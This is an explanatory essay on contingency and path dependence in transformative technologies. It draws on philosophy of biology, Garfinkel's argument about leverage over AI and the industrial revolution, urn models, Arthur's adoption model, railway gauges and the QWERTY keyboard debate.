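# Path dependence and contingency in the course of transformative technologies

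## What it means for a technology's course to be open

A transformative technology is one whose spread changes society about as much as agriculture or industrialisation did. Agriculture began in the Near East roughly 12,000 years ago, when hunter-gatherers started to plant crops and keep herds. Over the following millennia, most people came to live in settled communities, many of them ruled by states. Industrialisation began in Britain between about 1750 and 1850. Coal, steam engines and factories took over work that muscle, wind and water had done, and the economic growth that started then has continued to the present. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) plots world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years, and no other technological change moved such measures as broadly as the industrial revolution.

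Historians, economists and philosophers disagree about whether changes of this size had to turn out as they did. A technology's course is open if it could lead to several different end states, and closed if nearly every route leads to the same one. An end state is a lasting condition, or a lasting pattern of change, that a society settles into after the technology has spread.

Openness is different from reversibility, though the two are easy to confuse. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change "practically irreversible" when no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. They give the example of electricity, whose removal now would very probably kill enormous numbers of people because hospitals and trade depend on it. But the fact that electricity is irreversible today doesn't settle whether a world without electric power was a real prospect in 1800.

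### Arrival, form and resulting society

People who argue about whether a technology was inevitable are often arguing about different things. One may mean its arrival, such as whether humans would eventually have taken up farming. Another may mean its form, such as which plants they sowed or which design of engine drove the mills. A third may mean the society that results, including its distribution of land and power.

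A firm answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose several inventors were so close to a working steam engine that somebody was bound to build one. That is evidence about the engine's arrival, but not about who would get the vote in the factory towns. Or suppose chance decided whether the farmers of some valley grew wheat or barley. If both crops store well and tax collectors can count either, states may have formed there regardless, in which case the technology's form was open but its effect on society was not. A machine's arrival might also depend on such rare conditions that whole continents go without it for centuries, even if it brings about much the same kind of city wherever it appears.

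Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give a modern example of a technology that has arrived but whose effects are still unsettled. They observe that any government with enough money can already conduct mass surveillance, and that this may permanently change the ability of authoritarian rulers to suppress dissent. In their judgement, whether it does depends more on politics than on technology. They also distinguish trajectories that become fixed as a technology is developed from those that become fixed through its use and its effects on society. The layout of the typewriter keyboard is an example of the first kind, while the second includes the effect of nuclear weapons on how great powers weigh the consequences of war. Studying how engineers chose a warhead design would explain little about that effect.

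### Importance without leverage

The practical interest of the subject lies in leverage, meaning the ability of people at a given time to change the long run in a direction they can foresee. It is tempting to suppose that the more a technology changes the world, the more leverage it gives to those who are present at its beginning. Ben Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk he gave in 2018 to a London conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out where effort does the most good), took that supposition apart. He was speaking about artificial intelligence, but the argument is general. He reconstructed the case he wanted to examine from three premises:

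1. Effects that carry forward to future generations matter more, ethically, than effects confined to the world today.
2. Technological progress will probably make the world very different from what it is now.
3. Among the technologies likely to bring especially large changes, AI stands out.

Many in Garfinkel's audience had concluded from these three premises that working on AI is a very good way to gain leverage over the future. He found the premises largely convincing but denied that they entail the conclusion, because they concern how much the future matters and how large the change will be, not whether anybody can steer it.

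As evidence, Garfinkel pointed to electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel, which are among the most consequential technologies anyone has developed. He found it very hard to imagine what an individual early in their history could have done to produce a lasting and foreseeably good effect. He then asked his listeners to picture an Englishman in 1780 who wants industry to "go well" in a way that would still make a difference in the twenty-first century. It is not clear that this man could have done much. In a 2020 interview, Garfinkel applied the same thought to a person living in 10,000 BC, just before farming began. Both people would have lived at the start of an enormous change, but perhaps neither could have done anything useful about it.

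In Garfinkel's account, leverage requires something that could go one way or the other. The result must also be likely to last, and someone must have been able to recognise beforehand whether it would be good or bad. He said that long-run importance is perhaps necessary for leverage, but certainly not sufficient.

A single transformative technology that gave nobody leverage is enough to show that a technology can be important without people being able to influence its course. It is harder to say whether 1780 is such a case. Garfinkel claimed only that it was hard to imagine what the Englishman could have done, which does not show that he could have done nothing. Garfinkel still thought that work on AI had at least plausible routes to a lasting effect, and that this put it well ahead of most alternatives, although he doubted for separate reasons that anyone would soon make irreversible decisions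 about AI. It is another question whether the early farmer and the Englishman are good models for people living through the development of AI.

The examples are also ambiguous, because the Englishman may have been powerless for any of three reasons. Industrial society may have been coming in much the same shape whatever anyone did. Several industrial societies may have been possible, with the choice among them emerging from millions of separate decisions, of which his was one. Or he may have been able to change the outcome, with a pamphlet or an investment, but had no way of knowing in which direction. The course of industrialisation was closed only in the first case; in the other two it was open, but he still could not steer it. Telling these cases apart requires a more exact idea of what it means to say that history could have gone differently.

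### Two senses of contingency

Contingency is the degree to which an outcome would have been different had earlier events gone differently. The philosophers who have worked hardest on the idea mostly study evolution, and they have not agreed on what it means. *Stray Thoughts on Contingency Following the MBL-ASU History of Biology Seminar* (Dresow, 2023) describes six days of discussion among historians, philosophers and biologists that ended without a settled definition. Dresow writes that a contingent outcome is, at a minimum, one that could have been otherwise. Many biologists also mean that the outcome was improbable, because a long series of particular events had to occur to produce it.

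John Beatty, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes two senses of "contingent." An event is contingent in itself if it might not have happened, or might have happened differently. It is contingent *upon* an earlier event if it happened because the earlier one did. Ereshefsky and Turner explain his view with a branching diagram in *Historicity and explanation* (2019). From point A, history can go to B1 or B2. It goes to B1, and from there it can go to C1 or C2. It goes to C1. B1 and C1 are both contingent in themselves, because B2 and C2 were real possibilities. C1 is also contingent upon B1, which led to it.

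In an invented example, A is an English valley whose textile mills run on river water. Either a local workshop raises the money to build an improved steam engine (B1) or its backers withdraw (B2). If the engine is built, the mills may move to the coalfield (C1) or stay by the river (C2). A full account of how the mills came to the coalfield includes two points at which events could have gone differently, and a historian who left out either would explain less.

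Eric Desjardins, a philosopher who has written with Beatty, describes the same structure in terms of probabilities. On his account, history matters only if more than one past and more than one outcome were possible, and the probability of an outcome depends on which past occurred. In Ereshefsky and Turner's example, the steps from A to B1 and from B1 to C1 each have a probability of 0.5, so C1 has a probability of 0.25. If the probability of B1 falls to 0.2, the probability of C1 falls to 0.1.

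That calculation assumes that B1 is the only way to C1. The assumption is worth relaxing in the study of technology, because much of the dispute is about whether other paths led to the same outcome. The table keeps the chance of B1 at 0.5 and varies the chance of reaching C1 without it. The figures are illustrative.

| How C1 can come about | Chance of C1 after B1 | Chance of C1 after B2 | Overall chance of C1 | Difference that B1 makes |
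|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only through B1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Equally well through either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mostly through B1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the middle row, a coin toss decides which of the two earlier events occurs, so both are contingent, but C1 does not depend on the result. If the backers withdraw, another workshop builds the engine and the mills have the same chance of moving. This is convergence, in which different histories lead to the same outcome. The last two rows have the same overall chance of C1, so the likelihood of the move to the coalfield does not distinguish them.

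### Replaying the tape

Beatty developed his distinction by reading Stephen Jay Gould, the palaeontologist whose book *Wonderful Life* (1989) made contingency famous. Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that came afterwards, and letting it run again, a thought experiment he called "replaying life's tape". He expected that any replay would take evolution down a radically different path. One of his cases was *Pikaia*, a Cambrian animal and the first known member of the group to which vertebrates belong. Many of its contemporaries died out. If survival was something like a lottery among equally well-adapted forms, *Pikaia* might have died out in a replay, and there might be no vertebrates.

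Beatty showed in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) that Gould described the experiment in two ways that do not quite match. In what Beatty calls the unpredictability version, the tape restarts from an identical point and the result differs anyway, so events are contingent in themselves. In the causal-dependence version, Gould slightly alters an early event and the consequences spread, so later events are contingent upon earlier ones. Beatty also combines the two, describing a contingent sequence as one in which the earlier states are necessary, or nearly necessary, for the outcome but do not guarantee it.

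A marble at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim. Its position does not causally depend on where it started and carries no trace of it. Gould held that evolution is different. Whales, like fish, have no legs, since swimming animals don't need them, but whales descend from four-legged ancestors and still have the remnants of a pelvis. A person who believes that technology has a single course believes, in effect, that societies are like the marble, strongly drawn to the same outcome wherever they start.

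In *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), the philosopher of history Yemima Ben-Menahem treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability. An outcome is close to necessary if it would have come about from a wide range of starting points, and highly contingent if a small change at the start would have prevented it. There can also be several stable outcomes, each reached from a different range of starting points. On this view, it is better to ask how much of the earlier world would have to change to avoid industrialisation than to ask whether it was inevitable.

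In *Contingency and History* (2016), Kim Sterelny, another philosopher of biology, asked why some historical trajectories are robust and others fragile. He concluded that robustness comes from processes that run through a whole population within fairly stable institutions, while contingency often comes from institutions of command and control, which concentrate decisions. Presumably this is because when thousands of households each decide how much land to sow, the eccentric choices largely cancel and removing any one household barely changes the total, but when a general or a king decides for everyone, no other decisions offset an eccentric one.

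Sterelny's contrast supports the second reading of the predicament of the Englishman of 1780, at least where industry grew through many competing firms and buyers. It also suggests that there might be leverage wherever a single office decides for many people. The idea is promising, but it comes from a set of contrasting cases and is not a general law, and Sterelny makes no claim about how contingent history is overall.

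McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, explain why it can matter which process made an outcome contingent. For some purposes, it is enough to call an outcome contingent without saying what produced it. But Gould wanted to show that natural selection alone cannot explain the large patterns in the history of life. Because natural selection can itself produce contingent results, he needed contingency that came from another source. The source also matters for technology. British industrialisation would be contingent whether it depended on where the coal lay or on a law that Parliament passed by a few votes, but only in the second case could some people have used that contingency to change the outcome.

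### Chance, ignorance and small causes

Contingency has several close neighbours, and arguments about inevitability regularly slide from one to another.

Chance is related to contingency but distinct from it. If a marble is dropped into the bowl blindfold, luck determines where it lands but not where it ends up, so chance at the start is compatible with no contingency at the end. There can also be contingency without chance. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, argues that the debate about inevitability is almost completely independent of the debate about determinism, the doctrine that any state of the world allows only one later state. He pictures a bundle of possible timelines. In a deterministic world the lines never split, but neighbouring lines may still drift far apart, in which case a slightly different start would have led to a very different finish. In an indeterministic world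 the lines split, but they may come together again.

Bouterse's example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914. An attempt on his life that day is compatible with both his death and his survival. Even a strict determinist can say this, because no historian's description of the morning is detailed enough to specify every cause. The war was inevitable, in a sense that matters to historians, if it still breaks out in nearly all the similar histories in which he survives. Otherwise it was contingent, whether or not the laws of physics left any room for chance.

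Beatty disagrees with part of this. He writes that narrative history would have no value in a fully deterministic world whose laws and starting conditions the reader already knew. Ereshefsky and Turner reply that no reader ever knows all of this, so people would want narratives even if determinism were true, and that an account of historical explanation need not depend on a disputed point of metaphysics. Their advice seems right for the study of technology, because we can ask whether farming leads to kings without first settling whether the world is deterministic.

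Contingency is also different from unpredictability. A person in 10,000 BC knew too little to predict taxation, but that doesn't show that taxation was avoidable. Predictable outcomes can also be contingent. In the last row of the table, anyone who knows that B1 has happened can forecast C1 with 90 per cent confidence, yet C1 depends heavily on B1. Ereshefsky and Turner add that historians properly write narratives about outcomes that were very likely all along. Their example, taken from Sterelny, is the historian Peter Turchin's account of why empires go through recurring periods of chronic instability. The process is long and has many stages, but the result does not depend on any particular person's decision.

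Sensitivity to initial conditions is the hardest of these to separate from contingency, since Ben-Menahem defines contingency in terms of it. The phrase usually describes systems, such as the weather, in which a slight difference at the start grows into a great difference later. Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required* (2017), objects that this leaves out where the initial difference comes from. To show sensitivity, one imagines rewinding the tape of history, changing something by hand and replaying it, but nobody intervened from outside in the real past. If one replays the tape without changing anything, the small differences have to arise by themselves, so the thought experiment covers how they arise as well as what they lead to.

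The objection matters for how much control people have over a technology's course. If the small differences that decide the course arise from decisions, somebody is choosing it, but if they arise by chance, the course is open and nobody is choosing it. Extreme sensitivity would not help the Englishman. If every trivial act redirected the following centuries, he would have immense influence, as would everyone else, but none of them would know in which direction. Desjardins also distinguishes outcomes that depend on where a process began from outcomes that depend on the route it took from there. The second idea leads to path dependence and to its strongest form, equilibrium dependence, in which the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on the past.

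### Levels of detail

Whether an outcome counts as contingent also depends on how finely one describes it. The biologist Jonathan Losos and his colleagues studied how lizards of the genus *Anolis* diversified on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, and *Replaying Life's Tape* discusses the results as a natural experiment on Gould's thesis. No species lives on more than one of these islands, so the outcome looks contingent at the level of species. But the same four types of lizard occur on every island, which makes the outcome look close to inevitable at that coarser level. One type lives on narrow twigs, has short legs and well-developed toe pads, moves slowly and relies on camouflage. Another has longer legs, lives on tree trunks and the ground, and runs down its prey. The other two are suited to other parts of the tree.

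Both descriptions are right, but they answer different questions. If one side has species in mind and the other has types, their dispute may never be resolved. Ben-Menahem likewise treats necessity and contingency as relative to a description. Bouterse makes a similar point about the history of science, where one side holds that a different past would have led to a "significantly different" science and the other denies it. Much of the disagreement depends on what each side counts as significant.

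How inevitable an outcome looks depends partly on how specifically it is described. Farming is at least as probable as wheat farming under a king, because every history that contains the second also contains the first. Anyone can therefore make history look more inevitable by describing its outcomes coarsely, or more accidental by adding details. A claim about contingency needs a stated level of detail and a reason for choosing that level. For a historian, the reason may be simple curiosity. For someone who hopes to influence the future, the relevant level is the coarsest one that still captures what makes an outcome better or worse. Such a description may not need to include which grain people grow, but it should include whether the people who grow it are free.

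### Significance, persistence, contingency

The philosopher William MacAskill built that concern with value into a test for judging how much an event matters in the long run. He presented it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) set it out more formally in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. The test applies to a state of affairs that a decision or other event brings about. The state's significance is its average value per unit of time, its persistence is how long it lasts, and its contingency is how much of it is due to the event. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance - persistence - contingency framework*, describes contingency as a matter of whether the same state of affairs would have come about eventually without the event.

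The book's example is the glyptodont, a huge armoured relative of the armadillo that died out about 12,000 years ago, after people had begun to hunt it. Its absence is highly persistent, since it may last until the end of the universe. But the extinction was probably not very contingent on whether any one hunter spared an animal, because the next band could still have killed it. To save the species, a hunter would have had to promote a norm against killing glyptodonts and get others to keep it.

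If contingency is the share of the duration that the event accounts for, the three quantities multiply:

long-run value of the event = significance × persistence × contingency

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula bears on the intuition that Garfinkel attacked. Suppose that a new source of power improves the world by 100 units of value a year and remains in use for 10,000 years. An inventor builds the first working model, but somebody else would have done so 50 years later. Her work accounts for 50 of the 10,000 years, so the contingency is 0.005 and the product is 100 × 10,000 × 0.005, or 5,000 units. Suppose also that a legislator secures a rule about how factory owners may treat their workers. The rule is worth 10 units a year and lasts 1,000 years, but without him no such rule would have existed in all that time, so the contingency is 1 and the product is 10,000 units.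 The source of power has a hundred times the total value of the rule, but the legislator made twice as much difference as the inventor.

This makes Garfinkel's point more exact. Importance, in the sense in which electricity and steel are important, is roughly significance times persistence. The argument he criticised considers only importance in this sense and leaves out contingency. The multiplication also shows that the three questions about a technology need separate estimates. The inventor's contribution concerns the technology's arrival, which may be barely contingent because others are close behind, while the legislator's concerns the resulting society, which may be highly contingent. Asking only whether steam power was inevitable would give the right answer about the inventor but miss the legislator's contribution.

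Contingency matches Garfinkel's condition for leverage that things could go either way, and persistence matches the condition that the result should last. The formula has no separate term for the remaining condition, that the person acting must judge correctly beforehand whether the effect will be good. Significance can be positive or negative, but a historian can determine which afterwards. The legislator has leverage only if he has good grounds for believing, at the time, that the rule will still be doing good when the factories it was written for have gone.

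## Path dependence and technological lock-in

An early event can change what happens next without changing the long-run outcome. Scott Page thought that people had stretched the term "path dependence" until it no longer explained anything, so in *Path Dependence* (2006) he distinguished two kinds. A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened earlier, and equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on what happened earlier. He refers to a distribution because a process can settle into a pattern without coming to rest. In early Stuart England, for instance, men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each eligible man held it about equally often.

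Page's larger example is the settlement of the American West, which politicians of the 1840s called "manifest destiny". He asks what would follow if they were right that nothing could stop it. Farmers, ranchers, trappers or gold-seekers might have led the way, and whether the north or the south of the continent developed first would have depended on which group did. The regions that gained people in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years. But if expansion was inevitable, people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. Expansion would then have been outcome-dependent but not equilibrium-dependent. Page does not claim to have proved that it was inevitable. His example also concerns only the broad pattern of settlement, and the gold might still have affected which Californian towns grew into cities.

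Because of this distinction, historians need stronger evidence to show that early events changed the long-run outcome. Showing that the events of one decade depended on those of the decade before establishes outcome dependence, but the long-run outcome may have been fixed anyway.

### Two urns

Page defines the difference precisely with an urn that starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds a new ball according to a fixed rule, and draws again.

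In the Polya urn, a standard device of probability theory, each ball drawn is returned along with a new ball of the same colour. If the urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown, drawing maroon first raises the chance of drawing it again from 1/2 to 2/3. A second maroon draw raises it to 3/4. Each new ball changes the share of maroon balls less as the urn fills. The first draw moves the share by about 17 percentage points and the thousandth by less than a tenth of a point, so the share eventually settles. It may settle at 80 per cent in one run and 63 per cent in another, and before the first draw every final share is equally likely.

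In the balancing urn, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn. Suppose an urn has, by chance, reached 60 maroon balls and 40 brown. The next ten draws will produce about six maroon balls and four brown, so six brown balls and four maroon are added, and the maroon share falls to about 58 per cent. The same happens in reverse when brown is ahead, so the share always tends to half. Yet the past affects every draw, since drawing a maroon ball makes brown more likely next time. Page (2005) observes in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* that history can matter at every moment without mattering in the long run. The ergodic theorem is a general result about when the long-run outcome must be unique in this way.

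Page uses "path dependence" more narrowly than most economists. He reserves it for processes in which the order of events can matter, and uses "phat dependence", an anagram, for those in which only the set of events matters. The Polya urn is phat-dependent. Three maroon draws and one brown leave four maroon balls and two brown, whatever order they came in, so the chance of maroon on the next draw is always 2/3. A jury is also phat-dependent if each member considers only how many others have said "guilty", but it becomes path-dependent if the jurors also give weight to who spoke first.

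Order matters in an urn if the number of added balls doubles with each draw, from one after the first to two after the second and four after the third. Drawing maroon, maroon, brown then leaves four maroon balls and five brown, while drawing brown, maroon, maroon leaves seven maroon and two brown. Reordering the same three draws thus changes the chance of maroon on the next draw from 4/9 to 7/9. Page suspects that historians usually have order in mind. He doubts that a biography of George Washington would explain equally well why Washington freed his slaves if its pages were shuffled. The broader sense of path dependence is enough, though, for asking whether a technology's course is open. In that sense, a process is path-dependent if its long-run outcome depends on which events happened earlier and not only on present conditions, as it does in the Polya urn.

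### Arthur's adoption model

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled people choosing between two techniques, each of which becomes more valuable as more people use it. He found that such a market may settle on an inefficient result even when everyone chooses rationally. Market shares can also become so fixed that ordinary policy measures may fail to change them, and knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict which technique will win.

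Arthur's 1989 article has a payoff table, which the economic historian Douglas Puffert simplifies. In it, some people prefer technique A and others prefer B, and they choose between them one at a time.

| Previous adoptions of the technique | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A to people who prefer A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Payoff of B to people who prefer A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
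| Payoff of A to people who prefer B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Payoff of B to people who prefer B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

A person's preference is worth 2 units, the same as 20 adoptions. Anyone who prefers B therefore chooses B while A's lead is below 20, is indifferent at exactly 20, and chooses A beyond that. Suppose 80 people have taken A and 59 have taken B. A newcomer who prefers B would get 16 units from A and 15.9 from B, so she takes A. Her choice widens A's lead, which gives the next person who prefers B a stronger reason to take A, and nobody takes B again.

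Until then, if each newcomer is equally likely to prefer either technique, the lead changes like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. By the usual formulas for such a series, one technique gains a decisive lead of 21 after 441 adoptions on average. A's chance of winning is 52 per cent when it leads by one adoption, 74 per cent when it leads by ten, and 98 per cent when it leads by twenty. One early adopter changes that chance by little more than two percentage points. The outcome is open, but nobody in particular decides it, and Garfinkel's Englishman of 1780 may have been in this position.

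Neither result is better overall in this version, since each disappoints the people who preferred the other technique. Arthur used a second table, in which everyone has the same tastes, to argue that a market could also settle on the worse of two techniques.

| Previous adoptions of the technique | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
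| Payoff of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

Suppose technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, and each adoption raises the next adopter's payoff by 0.1. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 0.3 with each adoption. The first adopter chooses A because its payoff is higher. The second also chooses A, which now offers 10.1, while B still has no users and remains at 4. Everyone who follows chooses A for the same reason. After 90 adoptions, A offers the next adopter 19, whereas B would have offered 31 if the previous 90 had chosen it. The total payoff for 100 adopters is 1,495 if they all choose A and 1,885 if they all choose B.

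Chance plays no part in this result. There are two stable outcomes, because B would keep its position if enough people had started with it. But a market that starts from zero always reaches A. An inferior result therefore doesn't prove that history could easily have gone differently.

*An Overview of Path Dependence*, by the economists Stephen Margolis and Stan Liebowitz (1997), criticizes the second table for leaving out the profit opportunity created by the gap between A and B. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars and a firm owns B. While A has no users, the firm has to offer the first adopter $6 to make B as attractive as A, the second $5.70, and so on down to nothing for the twenty-first, about $63 in all. The hundredth adopter values B at $33.70 and an unused A at $10, so by then the firm can charge enough to recover its outlay many times over. The owner of A can offer discounts too, but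 has less to gain.

Margolis and Liebowitz add that people who can foresee how many others will follow would choose B without any discount. Their claim depends on reading the table to mean that every user's payoff rises as the total number of users grows. According to Puffert, however, Arthur assumed that each person's payoff depends only on how many people adopted the technique before them. The first adopter of B then gets 4 however many people follow, so foresight alone gives her no reason to choose it. Arthur also assumed that nobody owned or promoted either technique. His model fits best where these assumptions hold and where, as the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in a foreword to Arthur's collected papers, people have limited information about the future.

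### Railway gauge

Paul David, the economic historian who developed the idea of path dependence alongside Arthur, named three conditions that keep a technique in use once it has gained a lead: technical interrelatedness, economies of scale, and investment that is hard to reverse (*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, 1985). Puffert applies these conditions to railway gauge, the distance between the rails.

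More than half of the world's railway routes have a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. George Stephenson, the British engineer, knew this gauge from a coal tramway near Newcastle. He used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for many early lines in Europe and North America. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and engineers since then have mostly favoured a gauge broader than Stephenson's. Puffert judges that the world's gauges would have been different if the rivals had won, or if Stephenson had learned his trade on almost any other mining tramway.

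The gauge has outlasted all the track and rolling stock of the 1830s, partly because of technical interrelatedness. Wheels have to fit the track, and since railways almost never replace everything at once, they replace each worn part with another of the same gauge. Increasing returns also favour the existing gauge, because a new line is worth more if trains can run straight through from its neighbours. Converting an existing network is also expensive. Spain has kept its own gauge, even though European integration has made the difference more costly, because conversion would cost an estimated five billion US dollars. Together these conditions produce technological lock-in, in which one technique stays in use because switching to a rival no longer pays for anyone acting alone.

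Positive feedback produced regional gauge standards rather than a single world standard. From the late 1830s, some engineers chose broad gauges to make room for more powerful locomotives, and from the 1860s others chose narrow ones that could follow tighter curves in rough country. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s. Most new lines adopted their neighbours' gauge, so each region became uniform. Some of the diversity between regions disappeared once it became costly enough. North American railways agreed on a continental standard soon after long-distance traffic grew, and Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its own gauge in 1892. Australia and Argentina still have three regional standards each.

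These conversions support Margolis and Liebowitz's view that people act to correct expensive mistakes. But wherever one gauge replaced others, the gauge that prevailed was one of the earliest. Puffert attributes the remaining waste mainly to limited foresight, since the first builders served local traffic and did not expect their lines to join into continental networks.

### Increasing returns and exclusion

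Page argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. In his urn models, a process has increasing returns if each occurrence of an outcome makes that outcome more likely in the next period.

To show that they are not necessary, he starts with an urn containing one red, one maroon, one green and one brown ball. Drawing a red ball adds a maroon one, and vice versa. Green and brown are paired in the same way. Each draw therefore makes the drawn colour less likely to come up next, and after the first draw its chance falls from 1/4 to 1/5. But painting the red balls maroon and the green balls brown would turn this into a Polya urn, so each pair's long-run share can be anything. Each colour supports its partner instead of itself, much as one institution may create favourable conditions for another.

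Page shows that increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence, using an urn that starts with one maroon ball and two brown. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour. Drawing brown adds only brown balls, two in the first period, four in the second, and so on, always twice the period number. A maroon first draw raises the chance of maroon from 1/3 to 2/5, and a brown first draw raises the chance of brown from 2/3 to 4/5. Both colours therefore have increasing returns, but brown's are so much stronger that the urn tends to 100 per cent brown in every run.

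Page thinks that the motor car followed this second pattern. Petrol, steam and electric cars competed about a century ago. All three had falling costs and gained from wider supply networks, and electric cars outsold petrol cars at first. But most Americans lived in the countryside, where petrol was easy to deliver in cans and there was hardly any electric supply. In his judgement, petrol would probably win almost every time if history were rerun a million times. The example shows that a technology with increasing returns can overtake an early leader even when only one outcome was likely.

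In his account, it matters more whether adopting one technique makes its rivals less valuable. He imagines five people whom a salesman visits repeatedly, each time offering one of two types of typewriter for $5. Person 1 values either type at $2, person 2 at $4, and so on up to $10. In the first case, each sale of a type adds $2 to what everybody will pay for that type and has no effect on the other. Persons 3, 4 and 5 buy at once, which raises the value enough for the other two to buy as well, and everyone ends up owning both types regardless of the order of sales.

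Suppose instead that each sale of one type takes $2 off the value of the other. If persons 3, 4 and 5 all begin with the first type, nobody will pay $5 for the second. If person 5 begins with the first type and person 4 with the second, both types sell. The order of early sales has changed the long-run result without any increasing returns. When increasing returns are also present, the two effects reinforce each other, so Page expects the most dramatic cases to involve both. He also treats a limit of one purchase per person as an exclusion of this kind. Arthur's adopters face that limit, since anyone who takes A cannot also take B.

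Limits on money, land, time and political power all mean that adopting one technology can rule out others. Anyone looking for path dependence in a new technology should therefore ask what its adoption uses up or crowds out, as well as whether it becomes cheaper with use.

### The dispute over QWERTY

David's own example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its type bars struck the paper from underneath, where the typist could not see, and they jammed if she pressed keys in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took over production in 1873, finished the layout and moved the R to the top row, which let a salesman type TYPE WRITER quickly from a single row.

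At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival designs had no type bars to jam, and some came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David attributed the dominance of QWERTY, Remington's layout, to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used that layout from the beginning. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Rearranging the keys cost manufacturers little, while retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence that a better system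 existed, he cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak had helped to design and patent. According to the experiments, retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days.

Margolis and Liebowitz re-examined the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard's superiority and found it poor. They traced most of the claims to Dvorak's own writings. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak had supervised the Navy study, which they judged "transparently rigged" in favour of his layout. Other studies found little or no advantage. Margolis and Liebowitz also argued that large firms with many typists would have switched on their own if the gain had been close to what the Navy reported.

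Puffert accepts much of the critics' case. The ergonomic studies that the two critics prefer put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6 per cent, while Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimates about 10 per cent. Puffert agrees that retraining would cost more than it gained on either figure. But he says that the critics never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but did not show that any did so in the years when it mattered. They also inferred from the vigorous competition among manufacturers that QWERTY must have been the most effective layout, which is plausible but also lacks direct evidence. Puffert is not neutral, since he was David's research assistant for the 1985 article, but he concedes that David's evidence for the feedback between typists and offices now looks inconclusive too.

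Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, has since challenged the idea that the layout was an accident. He finds that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ, were highly efficient adaptations to local needs and technical problems. This would weaken the case that QWERTY won by chance, but it would not explain why the layout outlasted the type bars that jammed. The evidence that people kept a layout because they had already learned it is much stronger than the evidence that keeping it left them much worse off.

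### How bad must the outcome be?

Much of the dispute is about when path dependence matters. Margolis and Liebowitz distinguish three degrees of it by the harm it does. In the first degree, an early choice commits people to a path that is as good as any other. Their example is a man who parts his hair on the left one day and does so for life. In the second, people come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew at the time. In the third, a better arrangement is or was achievable and worth what it would take to adopt, but people still fail to adopt it. Only the third degree would be a market failure, and they hold that the famous examples do not demonstrate it.

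David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that path dependence is a property of a process, whereas the degrees classify its results by efficiency. He also found the third degree barely coherent, because if everyone would gain from a change even after paying all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have made it. The rarity of such cases is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about whether the past shapes the present. He uses "lock-in" to mean only that a system has come close to a stable equilibrium and will stay there until something from outside disturbs it. The equilibrium may be the best available, merely as good as the others, or one that everybody would like to have avoided.

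David also objected to treating the cost of escaping lock-in as a given. A change may be too expensive today because of earlier decisions that could have gone differently at little cost. Puffert notes that more than efficiency is at stake. Firms care a great deal about which of them owns the winning standard, even if consumers would do equally well with either standard.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Margolis and Liebowitz ask whether anyone could profitably have intervened, while David asks whether earlier events selected the outcome. Whether the outcome was open depends on the answer to David's question. The critics' question is still useful, because it requires anyone who finds an open choice to say how much that choice mattered.

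Their best example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had a two-year head start, but its first cassettes held only an hour, too short for a film or a football game. Rival VHS cassettes ran longer, and buyers switched to them. The market left its first standard for one that suited most users better. But Puffert adds that suppliers and distributors also joined the VHS side because they saw others joining it and expected it to win, so VHS benefited from positive feedback as well as a real advantage.

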